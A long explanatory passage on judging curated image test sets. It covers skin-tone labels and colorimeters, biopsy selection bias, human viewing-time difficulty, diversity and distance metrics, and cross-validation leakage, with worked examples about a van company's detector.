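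Alpha is high despite the low exact agreement because the disagreements were small compared with the spread of the labels. Suppose the 12% of pairs that were more than one step apart all differed by two steps. The average squared disagreement would be 0.492 × 1 + 0.12 × 4, or about 0.97. Labels spread evenly over ten shades have an average squared difference of 16.5, so alpha would be 1 − 0.97/16.5, or 0.94. If most of the people had been in the middle shades and the labels had a variance of 2, the same disagreements would have given an alpha of only 0.76, so sampling every shade equally raised alpha a lot.

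Matias and colleagues did not compare any labels with an instrument, so it is unclear whether the instruction to ignore race worked. They also trained a model on the labels and used it to audit popular face datasets, so any bias in the labels could have affected the audit. They found few people in shades 6 to 10 in any of the datasets. That shortage is probably real, but the exact shares are doubtful because the model matched the human label for only 43% of its test images, although it was within one step for 87%. The largest source of people in shades 7 to 10 was a collection of African faces, so the model may also have learned to use facial features, or the look of that collection's photographs, to judge skin tone.

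### Perceived tone and physical tone

Some researchers would not count the race effect as an error. Schumann and colleagues, who include Monk, want labels that match social perception, because the skin tone other people perceive is linked to a person's wages, education and health. They recruited photographers instead of dermatologists partly because dermatologists in a pilot study tended to estimate the tone of skin hidden under clothing. If people see a White face as lighter than a Black face with the same colorimeter reading, a label for perceived tone should reflect that difference.

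Schumann and colleagues tested their labels against Monk's own. They collected 25 ratings, five from each of five countries, for every photograph in a set showing 19 people. For 18 of the 19, the median rating was within one step of Monk's. This is good evidence that trained labellers use the scale as its creator intended, but not that their labels match physical colour, because Monk also judged by eye and may see faces the same way the labellers do. Perception also varied by place. Photographers in India mostly rated one subject 3 to 5, while photographers in the United States rated the same subject 5 to 7.

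Perceived tone is the right measure for some questions, such as whether an image search returns enough people whom users would see as dark-skinned, but not for finding out why a camera or sensor fails. Suppose a face recogniser makes more mistakes on Black faces because it had few of them in training, and skin colour makes no difference. With accurate labels, its developer could compare Black and White people of the same colour and see that the gap remains. If the labels shift by two steps with race, Black and White people with the same label differ in actual colour, and the developer might attribute the gap to colour and waste months improving the exposure of dark skin.

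A tester who needs physical skin tone can check the labelling procedure on a small group of people. The van company could measure 100 volunteers with a colorimeter, film them with its vans' cameras and mix the frames into its labellers' normal work. The regression would then show how much the labels shift with race, clothing or street lighting. Adding volunteers would help more than adding labellers, because the company could learn little from only eight faces.

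### Two colorimeters can disagree

The instrument needs checking too. Sooriyaarachchi and colleagues measured the foreheads of 52 people with two commercial devices, the Delfin SkinColorCatch and the Nix Spectro 2. Each device gave nearly the same result on repeated measurements (intraclass correlations of 0.989 and 0.966), and their ITA values had a correlation of 0.91. But the Nix values averaged 35.73° lower, which is more than the width of most ITA categories. One person who reported having the lightest Fitzpatrick type got a Nix reading of −32°, which counts as dark.

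An offset this large can decide whether a group passes a diversity rule. Draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration for testing pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen by shining light through the skin, requires at least 12.5% of participants, or seven in a group of 52, to have an ITA below −50°. The Delfin put two people below the threshold and the Nix put nine, so the same group would fail with the Delfin and pass with the Nix. Shofi (2025) summarises a study of 789 people in which different methods also gave different proportions of light, medium and dark skin for the same participants.

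The regression test is less vulnerable to this problem. If an instrument reads too low by the same amount for everyone, only the constant changes, not the race coefficient. However, the gap between these two devices was wider for lighter skin (about 42° against 30°), so the size of a bias in ITA could depend on the device. Lightness is a safer basis for the test because the devices' L* readings correlated at 0.98.

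### Biopsies and the lesions nobody biopsied

For skin cancer, the independent measure is a biopsy. A doctor removes tissue and a pathologist examines it under a microscope, so the diagnosis doesn't depend on how the lesion looks in a photograph. Pathologists sometimes disagree about borderline samples, but their errors have little to do with the camera or the lighting. Labels confirmed by biopsy are therefore much more reliable than labels based on a dermatologist's opinion of the photograph.

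A biopsy-confirmed image set leaves out nearly all lesions that look harmless, because doctors mostly biopsy the ones that look suspicious. Suppose a clinic sees 10,000 lesions, of which 100 are melanomas, a dangerous skin cancer. Its doctors biopsy 90 of the melanomas and 400 of the 9,900 harmless lesions. A classifier then examines photographs of all 10,000.

| | Biopsied | Not biopsied | All lesions |
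|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas the classifier flags | 85 of 90 (94%) | 2 of 10 (20%) | 87 of 100 (87%) |
| Harmless lesions the classifier clears | 240 of 400 (60%) | 9,310 of 9,500 (98%) | 9,550 of 9,900 (96%) |

Testing only on the biopsied lesions would overstate how well the classifier finds melanomas and greatly understate how well it recognises harmless lesions. Melanomas would also make up 18% of the test images, compared with 1% of the lesions the clinic sees.

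Including lesions without a biopsy avoids this selection, but then someone has to assume what they are. Weir and colleagues ran a melanoma classifier on 587 images of lesions that dermatologists had examined and left alone, and assumed all were benign. The classifier gave higher average melanoma scores to lesions on skin of Monk shades 8 and 9. This may mean more false alarms for people with dark skin, but only 38 images were in those two shades. Also, if dermatologists overlook melanomas more often on dark skin than on light skin, some of the high scores may be correct. Examining the same patients again a year or two later, or looking them up in a cancer registry, would reveal some of the missed melanomas without a biopsy of every lesion.

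## Measuring whether the images are hard, varied and typical enough

A hospital could confirm every label in its test set by biopsy and still have only easy cases from one clinic. Makers of test sets often address this concern by calling their sets "challenging", "diverse" or "representative". Testers can measure each of these properties, but the results need careful interpretation.

### Timing how long people need to see an image

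Mayo, Cummings and colleagues (2023), in *How hard are computer vision datasets?*, measured difficulty by how briefly an image can appear before people stop recognising it. They took 2,500 photographs from ImageNet and 2,500 from ObjectNet, a test set of household objects that people photographed in their own homes. ObjectNet's makers controlled for biases such as typical backgrounds, so that models could not rely on them. Both samples covered the same 50 classes, including bananas, padlocks and hair dryers. The method has six steps:

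1. Crop each image to a square around the object, so that viewers do not have to search for it.
2. Show a cross for half a second to fix the viewer's gaze, then show the image for 17, 50, 100, 150 or 250 milliseconds, or for 10 seconds. Only the longest duration leaves time to look at several parts of the image.
3. Cover the screen for half a second with a mask, here a scrambled version of the same image, which disrupts any further processing of what the viewer saw.
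4. Ask the viewer to choose the object from a grid of all 50 class names. There is no time limit, and viewers who are unsure must guess, which gives them a 2% chance of being right.
5. Collect answers from seven people at each duration, or 42 per image, without showing anyone the same image twice.
6. Find the shortest duration at which more than half the viewers are right. This is the image's minimum viewing time.

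If two of seven people recognise a padlock at 50 milliseconds and five of seven at 100, its minimum viewing time is 100 milliseconds.

The experiment involved 2,647 online workers. After removing 229 images, mostly for faults such as wrong labels or bad crops, Mayo and colleagues were left with 200,382 judgements on 4,771 images. They paid the workers about $15,000 in total, and estimate that testing a few hundred images from another set would cost hundreds of dollars.

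They also tested 200 of the images on 12 people in a laboratory with a fast monitor. At 17 milliseconds, these people were about half as accurate as the online workers, probably because many home screens had displayed the image for about twice as long as intended. At 10 seconds, they were nearly always right, about 10 percentage points better than the online workers. The online viewing times are therefore approximate, although the two experiments broadly agreed.

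Seven viewers per duration is also a small sample, so an image that 40% of people would recognise at 17 milliseconds has a 29% chance of passing the threshold at that duration by luck. For ranking individual images, Mayo and colleagues provide a steadier score, the number of wrong answers out of all 42.

### How easy the standard sets were

ImageNet and ObjectNet both leaned heavily towards images that are easy for people. Mayo and colleagues estimate that slightly under 90% of a model's measured performance comes from such images. The spread of difficulty for people was almost the same in both sets, even though models find ObjectNet much harder.

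Part of that similarity may come from how the researchers chose the images. They used every ImageNet test image in the 50 classes, but only ObjectNet images where the cropped object was centred and clear. They also dropped some images as unrecognisable. So ObjectNet as a whole may be harder for people than the sample suggests.

When most images in a set are easy, the overall score can hide both failure and progress on the hard ones. Suppose 90% of the images are easy, and a model is right on 95% of the easy images and 45% of the hard ones. Its overall score is 90%. If a new version is right on 65% of the hard images, the overall score rises by only two points.

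Average scores don't show how accuracy varies with the viewing time people need to recognise an image. The table therefore gives accuracy separately for images that most people recognised at 17 milliseconds and for those that most people recognised only at 10 seconds.

| Model | ImageNet, 17 ms | ImageNet, 10 s | ObjectNet, 17 ms | ObjectNet, 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 94.4% | 64.7% | 80.3% | 27.0% |
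| ViT-L/16 (a larger, newer design) | 98.8% | 80.7% | 96.6% | 44.9% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98.1% | 72.3% | 97.4% | 70.1% |

CLIP did about as well on the hard ObjectNet images as on the hard ImageNet ones, while the other two models did far worse on the ObjectNet images. Mayo and colleagues had given every model except CLIP extra training on ImageNet pictures of the 50 classes, which may explain some of the contrast. People in the laboratory were nearly perfect even on the hardest images. This follows partly from how the images were grouped, because an image enters the 10-second group only if most online viewers recognised it at that duration.

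### What later models have done to the gap

Newer models have closed the average gap between ImageNet and ObjectNet. *Perception Encoder* (Bolya, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that its model scored 88.2% on the 113 ObjectNet classes that overlap with ImageNet, and 85.4% on ImageNet. The model scored 79.0% on all 313 ObjectNet classes. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its model, trained without labels or captions, scored 13 points higher on ObjectNet than its predecessor.

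These scores do not show whether the gap on hard images has closed. If a tenth of the images were hard, a model could score 88.2% by getting 98% of the easy ones right and every hard one wrong. The real models surely do better than that on the hard images, but nobody seems to have published their scores split by minimum viewing time.

Strong models still did poorly in 2026 on tasks that require longer looking. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six models on 85 visual problems, such as counting matching silhouettes scattered across a picture. The best model, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6%, while three people averaged 96.1%. *Visual serial processing deficits explain divergences in human and VLM reasoning* (2025) found that on tasks involving geometric concepts, the longer people took to answer, the less accurate the models were, with a correlation of −0.73. Response time differs from minimum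 viewing time, but both suggest that the time people need for an image can help predict where models fail.

### Hard for whom, and under what conditions

People and models do not always find the same images hard. In *GestaltBench* (2026), a test of recognising shapes from scattered visual cues, the best model scored 88% on one family of images, while people scored 71%. On another, people scored 89% and no model scored above 18%. A set can also be hard because its images are ambiguous, in which case low scores are weak evidence about the model.

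Timed viewing can help separate these cases. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) used it to test people on counting questions about altered pictures of animals. People answered 50% of the questions correctly after 0.2 seconds and about 94% after longer viewing, while models averaged about 2%. The pictures were therefore clear enough for people who had time to look.

A human score is hard to interpret without the viewing conditions. *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 35,136 answers from 153 people to questions about images from ten benchmarks. Most questions had two possible answers. Online participants were right 66.9% of the time when they saw an image for 80 milliseconds and read the question afterwards, and 81.0% of the time when they read the question first and could look for as long as they liked. Thirteen of 20 models beat the people limited to 80 milliseconds,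 but only six beat those with unlimited time. Of 101 papers introducing such benchmarks, 52 gave no human score and only one stated a time limit.

People are not a perfect reference even when they have unlimited time. V*, a test of finding small details in large pictures, has a published human score of 98.95%, but Kang and colleagues measured only 60.6% under their most favourable condition, probably because some targets were too small to make out on a fixed-size display. A van company that calls its images challenging should say whether the people in them were hard to see, hard to find or too small on the labeller's screen.

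Models can estimate difficulty more cheaply, but their estimates miss much of what makes images hard for people. Mayo and colleagues tried three measures: how early in training a network learns an image, how many layers it needs to reach its answer, and how small a change makes it fail. Together, these sorted images into short, medium and long viewing times with only 47.7% accuracy. Human tags for features such as pose and background didn't explain the viewing times either. *L-WISE* (2024) predicted human errors better by using the score that a network gives the correct class after being trained to resist small changes designed to fool it. A score like this could help find candidates for a hard set, but people should check a sample.

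### What makers mean by "diverse"

Datasets can vary in so many ways that the word "diverse" means little without a definition. Of the 135 supposedly diverse datasets that Zhao and colleagues reviewed, only 52.9% explicitly justified the need for diverse data. Dataset makers used the word to mean a range of objects, places, writing styles or annotators. Even makers who meant the same thing measured it differently. For example, one set of crowd images used three weather categories, while another dataset used nine.

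For 48.5% of the datasets, the makers also tested their claim indirectly, by how well a model performed. That measures the wrong thing if the model has learned a shortcut, as the X-ray classifier did when it recognised chest drains. About three-quarters of the datasets came with no discussion of the collection method's limits.

Zhao and colleagues recommend first defining the kind of variety, then choosing something measurable to represent it. "Segment Anything", the paper that introduced SA-1B, does this for the shapes of objects in that set of 11 million photographs, whose countries were taken from their captions. It divides the area of each object's outline by the area of the tightest outline around it with no inward curves, and subtracts the result from 1. A ball scores about 0 and a bicycle much higher. The calculation is easy to repeat, and it clearly measures shape rather than geographic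 variety.

### A single number for variety

The Vendi Score tries to measure variety without a list of categories. A tester first turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and calculates the similarity of every pair, with 1 for identical images. The similarities form a table with one row and one column per image, which the tester divides by the number of images. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, which add up to 1, then

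Vendi Score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The result works like a count of effectively different images. A thousand copies of one image score 1, a thousand images with nothing in common score 1,000, and 500 copies of each of two unrelated images score 2.

In *Dataset Diversity Metrics and Impact on Classification Models* (March 2026), Sourget, Claßen and colleagues tested whether such scores predict which images make good training data. They trained networks on five selections from 108,076 chest X-rays to detect collapsed lungs. The X-rays came from a Spanish hospital with two makes of scanner. The table gives Vendi Scores computed from raw pixels and from the embeddings of Inception, an image classifier. It also gives each network's AUC, the chance that the network rates a random X-ray with a collapsed lung as more suspicious than a random one without (0.5 for guessing).

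| Training images | Vendi, pixels | Vendi, Inception | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2.96 | 5.24 | 0.796 |
| Women only | 3.09 | 5.19 | 0.762 |
| Men only | 2.75 | 5.07 | 0.813 |
| Philips scanner only | 2.87 | 6.07 | 0.652 |
| Imaging Dynamics scanner only | 2.56 | 3.96 | 0.546 |

Training on the men's images gave the highest AUC, although they were among the least varied by either score. The Philips images had the highest Inception-based variety score, but the network trained on them did poorly. None of the image or metadata scores that work without a reference set had a rank correlation above 0.4 with AUC. Variety in the meaning of the radiology reports, measured with text embeddings, had a correlation of 0.8, but its values for the five selections were identical to two decimal places.

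Five selections are too few to settle the matter, and they differed in more than variety. The Imaging Dynamics selection, for example, contained only 36 collapsed lungs, compared with 306 in the full set. Still, these results don't support citing a high Vendi Score as proof that data is useful.

### The second scanner

Sourget and colleagues also asked a radiology resident what makes a collection of chest X-rays diverse. The resident named the scanner first, because manufacturers process images differently, which changes the texture. The resident considered patients' sex useful mainly as a clue to how common a disease is, and thought severity mattered little because chest X-rays show it poorly. This is only one resident's view, but it gives a clear reason to collect images from several scanners.

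Adding images from a second scanner to the training set also gave the network a shortcut. Collapsed lungs appeared in 0.63% of the Philips training images and 0.08% of those from Imaging Dynamics, so a network could improve its predictions just by recognising the scanner. The network trained on images from both scanners gave a low probability of collapsed lung to all three Imaging Dynamics test images that showed one, while a network trained only on Philips images gave them higher probabilities.

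Three images is a very small sample, but the AUCs support the same conclusion. The network trained on all the data scored 0.796 on the whole test set, but only 0.636 on Philips images and 0.525 on Imaging Dynamics images. A program that ignored the lungs and rated every Philips image as more suspicious than the others would score about 0.73 on the whole test set. Much of the network's overall score may therefore come from telling the scanners apart.

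Diversity metrics cannot detect whether something other than the disease reveals the label, because they compare images without considering the labels. A hospital that adds a scanner should count the diseased and healthy patients for each machine and report accuracy separately for each. It can also hide the relevant part of each image and train a simple model on the rest, as *Recommendations on test datasets for evaluating AI solutions in pathology* (Homeyer, Geißler and colleagues, 2022) suggests. If the model still beats chance, something other than the disease is revealing the label.

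### Comparing records with the target population

The simplest test of typicality uses metadata, the recorded facts about each image, such as when and where it was taken. Homeyer and colleagues advise test makers to define the target population before collecting anything, then compare how each recorded feature is distributed in the set and in that population. In pathology, those features might include patients' ages, their diagnoses and the scanners used.

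Comparing one feature at a time can miss a serious gap. Suppose that in the van company's logs, half the driving is at night and 30% is on wet roads. Its new test set matches both figures but has a different share of images showing wet roads at night.

| Conditions | Share of driving | Share of test set |
|---|---|---|
| Day, dry | 35% | 20% |
| Day, wet | 15% | 30% |
| Night, dry | 35% | 50% |
| Night, wet | 15% | 0% |

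The total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute differences, is a useful summary. Here it is 30%, so the company would have to replace 30% of its images to match the driving. Reweighting could correct the other shares, but it could not supply results for wet nights.

As more features are added, most combinations of them soon contain too few images to compare. Metadata also cover only what somebody recorded. The resident thought the differences came from the algorithm that produced each image, but the X-ray collection lists the scanner's manufacturer and not the algorithm.

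The population figures may also be missing or open to argument. "Segment Anything" groups the countries in SA-1B by income, but a user could reach different conclusions depending on whether they compare those shares with the world's people, the world's photographs or a particular product's customers. In pathology, Homeyer and colleagues call the target population "elusive" because developers can describe it only roughly. The population also changes as laboratories buy new scanners and see different patients. Homeyer and colleagues suggest collecting every case that arrives over a fixed period, such as a year, which makes a typical sample possible without a full list of features.

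### Comparing embeddings by Fréchet distance

A tester can compare content that nobody recorded by drawing a random sample from the target population and embedding both sets of images. The Fréchet distance treats each set of embeddings as a bell-shaped cloud and compares the clouds' centres and spreads:

d² = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average embeddings, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariance matrices, which record how the embedding values vary together, and Tr adds up a matrix's diagonal. Identical sets have a distance of 0. When the embeddings come from an Inception network, d² is called the Fréchet Inception Distance, which developers of image generators use widely. Testers of driverless cars use related distances to compare traffic scenarios.

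With a single number per image, the formula reduces to (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)², where μ is the mean and σ is the standard deviation. If brightness has a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30 in the road images, and a mean of 120 and a standard deviation of 20 in the test images, the result is 400 + 100 = 500.

Sourget and colleagues used this distance to compare their training selections with the test images. The full selection was closest, at 0.57. Selecting by sex raised the distance to about 2.8, and selecting by scanner raised it to 9.8 for Philips and 13.2 for Imaging Dynamics. This fits the resident's view that scanners matter most. The rank correlation between closeness and AUC, calculated from the published figures, is 0.7. With only five selections, a random order would produce a correlation at least that high about 12% of the time.

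The distance does not detect differences that leave the averages and covariances unchanged. Suppose half the road images have a brightness of 70 and half have 130, while the test images form a bell curve around 100 with a standard deviation of 30. The distance is 0, although the test set has many medium-bright scenes that the vans never encounter. Omitting rare cases also barely changes the distance. If one road image in 1,000 shows a child stepping out from behind a van, leaving all of these images out of the test set moves the average by only about a thousandth of the gap between them and the rest.

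The result also depends on how many different images the tester has. When Sourget and colleagues resampled their full training set to get a 95% interval, it ran from 0.67 to 0.68, which excludes their own estimate of 0.57, probably because each resample repeats some images and leaves out about 37% of the originals. A tester therefore needs a baseline, such as the distance between two random samples of road images, each as large as the test set. If the test set is no farther from the road images than those two samples are from each other, it passes, at least on the differences the embedding captures.

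### Blind spots in the embedding

An embedding model discards some features of an image, and these can include the difference a tester is looking for. Kang and colleagues note that models like CLIP, which embed images and text separately, are known to lose details of how objects relate to each other. Such a model might give nearly the same embedding to an image of a child in front of a van and an image of a child behind it. The choice of layer also matters, since Bolya and colleagues found that their model's best features for tasks such as judging depth were in its middle layers, not at its output.

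Different embeddings can reverse a conclusion about the same images. Sourget and colleagues also measured nine sets of handwritten digits, some with strokes that software had thinned, thickened, broken or swollen. By Vendi Score, the thinned digits ranked first for variety when compared by pixels, fifth by the directions of their edges, and eighth by Inception. Each ranking follows from what the embedding records, so the maker of a set could pick the embedding that makes it look most varied.

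Zhao and colleagues recommend calculating diversity metrics with several embeddings suited to the kind of variety claimed. Specialists can also choose which features to measure. Sourget and colleagues cite a medical version of the Fréchet distance that uses clinically meaningful features and tracks performance on later tasks better than existing measures do. Such features can omit something important, but a doctor can read the list and say what is missing.

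The objection weakens the evidence from small distances more than from large ones. A distance well above the baseline shows that the sets differ in some way, even if the cause is a harmless change in image compression. A small distance shows only that the embedding detected no difference. It is even weaker evidence that the sets are alike if the embedding model is related to the model under test, since both may fail to detect the same things.

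A tester can check an embedding for a particular blind spot by introducing a known difference between two sets of images. The van company could take two random samples of road images, remove every cyclist from one, and measure the distance again. If the distance hardly changes, the embedding cannot show whether the test set has enough cyclists, and the company will have to count them.

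## What cross-validation can and cannot show about a curated set

A developer who has only one curated set can train a model on part of it and test the model on the rest. Cross-validation repeats this until every image has been used for testing. It makes good use of scarce images, but it compares the set only with itself, so what it can show depends on how the developer divides the images.

### How k-fold cross-validation works

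Suppose the van company also wants to train a detector on its 1,000 curated images. With k-fold cross-validation, its engineers would:

1. Shuffle the images and divide them into k equal parts, called folds. If k is 10, each fold has 100 images.
2. Set one fold aside and train a detector on the other 900 images.
3. Test the detector on the fold they set aside.
4. Repeat for each of the other folds, training a new detector from scratch each time.
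5. Average the ten scores.

In leave-one-out cross-validation, each fold is a single image. This leaves the most data for training, but *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (2024) warns that the method can distort the result. If a set has 500 images with pedestrians and 500 without, holding out one with a pedestrian leaves 499 with and 500 without, so the held-out image's class is always slightly underrepresented in the training data.

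Every fold comes from the same selection process, whatever the value of k. The company's surplus of daytime images therefore appears in every random fold, and the detector will score about 90% on each one, although it would score 82.5% on the road. The average score across folds estimates accuracy on other images chosen the same way. Close agreement between the folds shows that training is stable, but not that the images resemble the vans' surroundings.

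A model can also score well in cross-validation by learning clues that exist only in the set, because a random split leaves those clues in both the training and the test images. *Identifying bias in CNN image classification using image scrambling and transforms* (2025) describes an experiment in which researchers cut a small, apparently blank patch of background from each image in several object-recognition sets. Classifiers given only the patches beat chance on every set, especially on those photographed under controlled conditions. The lighting or the camera had presumably varied with the object.

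### Splitting by patient or camera

Random folds can overstate accuracy even on images chosen the same way if several images show the same patient. A model may then recognise the patient instead of the disease. This is a form of data leakage, in which information from the test images reaches the model during training. Developers can prevent it by putting all of a patient's images in the same fold.

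*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies, mostly of brain scans. In one study, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the data were split so that no patient appeared in both the training and test data. The 27 studies that clearly split by patient reported an average accuracy of 78.5%, while those with a high risk of leakage reported 95% to 99%. The comparison within one study is better evidence of leakage's effect, because the 44 studies also differed in their patients and tasks.

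How much the score falls depends on the measure. *Artificial intelligence framework for multi-pathology risk assessment from retinal fundus images* tested a classifier for 15 eye diseases. Splitting by patient cut its macro-F1 from 0.931 to 0.623. Macro-F1 counts both missed cases and false alarms and weights every disease equally. The AUC fell only from 0.976 to 0.934, so reporting AUC alone would have made the leakage look minor. The new split also changed the mix of diseases, which may explain part of the fall.

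Many developers still split by image, even when they could group images by source. *MalariaNet* describes a popular set of 27,558 blood cells from about 200 patients' slides. Every filename includes the slide's identifier, yet researchers usually split the set cell by cell. Because each slide has nearly 140 cells on average, almost every slide ends up on both sides of the split. Other sets don't allow a proper split. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* uses a public archive of 1,224 images from 230 patients that doesn't show which images belong to which patient.

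Splitting by patient doesn't correct for how the images were selected. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of dental X-ray studies, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed a patient-level split. Nearly all the studies had also excluded poor-quality images, which made their sets easier than the images seen in routine practice. No split would show the effect of this exclusion, because the excluded images are not in any fold.

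Wildlife cameras cause a similar problem, since each one photographs the same trees for months. *Democratising Camera Trap AI* (2026) warns that models "tend to learn the cameras as much as the animals". Keeping each camera's images in the same fold exposes this. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (Fergus, 2026) cites an experiment with 47,279 Canadian photographs in which the best model's accuracy fell from 95.6% at the training locations to 68.7% at new ones. The van company should at least keep all frames from one drive in the same fold, and preferably all frames from one route.

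### Finding copies across the split

Leakage also occurs when the same photograph, or one taken a second later, is in both the training and the test data. Fergus, who was building a classifier for British wildlife, looked for related images in an archive of 48,364 in three ways:

- Filenames linked images from the same burst or the same few minutes, but only 38% of the images had usable names.
- A perceptual hash, a short code for an image's pattern of light and dark, found copies that someone had resized or saved again.
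- Embeddings found images with very similar content.

He grouped all images connected by a chain of links and assigned each whole group to training, validation or testing. Matches from perceptual hashes need a second check because different dark night pictures can have similar hashes. In another study, *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure*, Fergus (2026) found 7,042 possible near-duplicates with perceptual hashes, but closer inspection showed that none were real.

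Even after the grouping, 16% to 18% of the British validation and test images shared a camera view with a training image but showed a different animal. The split therefore removed near-copies but did not test the classifier at new locations.

Copies can turn up in a supposedly separate test set too. Fergus also tested the classifier on photographs from MammalWeb, a citizen-science project, and found that 1,039 of 21,640 (4.8%) were exact copies of images in his archive. If the classifier had been right on all the copies and on 88.8% of the rest, the copies would have raised its score by only about half a point. Shared sites were a greater worry, because the copies came from 25 of the 51 contributors, whose other photographs might show the same places as the training images. Fergus removed every sequence that contained a copy, then separately scored 1,850 images from the 26 contributors with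 no copies. The classifier was right on 90.3% of these, compared with 88.8% of the whole cleaned set. These results show no sign that shared sites inflated the score, although the smaller set can't rule out a difference of a point or two.

### Later dates, other sources and outside sites

Splitting by date shows whether a model depends on conditions that change, such as the season. Jeon, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons and Open Questions from a Unified Study of Camera-Trap Species Recognition*, divided each camera's photographs into intervals of about 30 days. On 20 cameras, models trained on everything up to one interval averaged 82.2% on the next. Models trained on images from all the intervals averaged 90.4% on held-out images. The second group had more training data, which explains some of the gap, but backgrounds and the mix of species also changed between intervals. A van company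 that trained on summer images and tested on winter ones might see a similar drop.

Leaving out one source at a time shows whether a model depends on a source's equipment, population or labelling habits. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (2024) explains the method for recordings of the heart's electrical activity. With data from five hospitals, a developer trains a model on four, tests it on the fifth, and repeats until each hospital has been the test source. Ordinary k-fold cross-validation overestimates accuracy at a sixth hospital, because every hospital it tests on also supplied training data. Leaving sources out gives a fairer estimate, but five hospitals still provide only five observations of how accuracy varies between hospitals.

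*Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias* (Torralba and Efros, 2011) applied a harsher version of cross-validation to images, training classifiers on one of six collections and testing them on the other five. For classifiers that looked for cars, average precision, which is high when images with cars rank above those without, fell from 53.4% on the collection used for training to 27.5% on the others. Such drops depend partly on how hard each collection is. A classifier trained to find people in ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet and averaged 33.9% elsewhere, mainly because two of the other collections were much easier. Developers should therefore report results for each source separately and compare each one with the result of a model trained on that source.

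An outside test uses images from places not represented in the training data, preferably collected by other people. Fergus tested a classifier for African wildlife on photographs from Kenya, Namibia and Malawi. Its macro-F1 was 0.991 on held-out images from its own collection and 0.902 on the outside images. The two scores aren't quite comparable, because the first test supplied crops of the animals, while the second required the whole system to find them. The outside test was more useful for comparing systems. Two single-step detectors trained on the same regional data were right on only about 55% of the outside images, compared with 90.1% for the two-step system, mostly because they found no animal in about a quarter of the images.

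The number of outside sites matters more than the number of images. On the 20,212 MammalWeb photographs left after cleaning, one of the models Fergus compared beat his own by 2.6 points when he gave credit for broad labels such as "squirrel". Resampling whole photo sequences gave a 95% interval of 1.8 to 3.3 points. Resampling contributors, a rough stand-in for sites, widened the interval to between −0.2 and 4.6 points, so the lead might not hold at new sites.

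An outside set also becomes less independent once it influences the design. Fergus chose his animal detector partly because it found about 97% of the animals in the MammalWeb set, compared with 84% for the alternative. *Artificial intelligence and triple negative breast cancer* recommends testing a locked model, one that the developers can no longer change.

The cause of a low score on outside data may be hard to identify. The eye-disease classifier was right for 64.7% of 68 clinic patients, with a margin of error of about 11 points. Its developers blamed patient leakage first, but the mix of patients also differed, with healthy eyes in 51% of the clinic's patients and about 21% of the original test images. The narrower splits can help separate such causes.

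### Guessing which collection an image came from

Another way to compare collections is to train a classifier to identify which one an image came from. If the collections were random samples of the same population, the classifier could do no better than chance on new images. Torralba and Efros introduced this test as a game called "Name That Dataset". They trained a simple classifier on 1,000 images from each of 12 popular collections, and it identified the source of 39% of new images, compared with 8% for guessing. It also beat guessing on cropped pictures of cars from five collections (61% against 20%). The collections differed in the cars they showed. For example, one favoured side views and ImageNet favoured racing cars.

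Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger web collections, YFCC, CC and DataComp. After training on a million images from each, their network named the right collection for 84.7% of held-out images, against 33.3% for guessing. They also confirmed that the method doesn't find differences where none exist, by dividing one collection at random into pretend datasets. The network could then only memorise which image belonged where, and this stopped working as the number of images grew.

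It is less clear what the differences are. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) removed different kinds of information from the images and trained a new classifier each time. In *What Are We Really Measuring?*, Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026) suspected that classifiers were using the images' original sizes, which differ between the collections and leave faint traces after resizing.

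| Study | What the classifier received | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Full images | 82.0% |
| | Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| | One-sentence captions written by a model | 63.8% |
| | Average colour only | 48.5% |
| Saleknia and Sabokrou | Full images | 84.2% |
| | Images shrunk to half the usual size, then enlarged | 70.9% |
| | Only the traces left by resizing | 88.5% |

The last row shows that a classifier can identify an image's collection without using the image's content. Saleknia and Sabokrou also gave their classifiers 1,000 meaningless textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in DataComp, and one classifier attributed 808 of them to DataComp. When they grouped the real images by content, without using the collections' names, the groups matched the collections only 47% of the time. They conclude that the differences in content are small.

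The collections do differ in content, so that conclusion goes too far, although the 84.7% figure exaggerates the difference. Grouping puts animals with animals and buildings with buildings, so it can miss a real difference in how common each subject is. With the same embeddings, a simple classifier trained on the collections' names was right 66.9% of the time, though it may have used some remaining traces of size. The captions are better evidence because a sentence about a dog in a stream contains almost no information about resizing.

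The van company could run this test on its curated images and an equal number of random frames from its logs. Guessing would score 50%. A classifier that used only whether an image showed day or night would score 65%, because 80% of the curated images and half of the random frames show daytime. The company should first save both sets at the same size and in the same format, or the classifier may learn those differences instead. A high score doesn't show that the difference between the sets affects the detector, so the staff would need to look at the images that the classifier labels with the most confidence.

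### Finding wrong labels with out-of-fold predictions

Cross-validation gives every image a prediction from a model that didn't train on it, called an out-of-fold prediction. A model that trained on a mislabelled image may have memorised the wrong label, but an out-of-fold prediction can contradict it. Confident learning, a method developed by the computer scientist Curtis Northcutt and colleagues, uses these predictions to find labels worth checking:

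1. Record the out-of-fold probability of every class for every image.
2. For each class, average its probability over the images that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. For each image, find the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds, and take the most probable of them.
4. If that class differs from the label, send the image to a person for review.

Suppose the threshold for "pedestrian" is 0.7. An image labelled "no pedestrian" goes to review if its pedestrian probability is 0.8. A probability of 0.6 isn't enough, even though it makes "pedestrian" the more likely label, because the model usually gives real pedestrians a higher probability.

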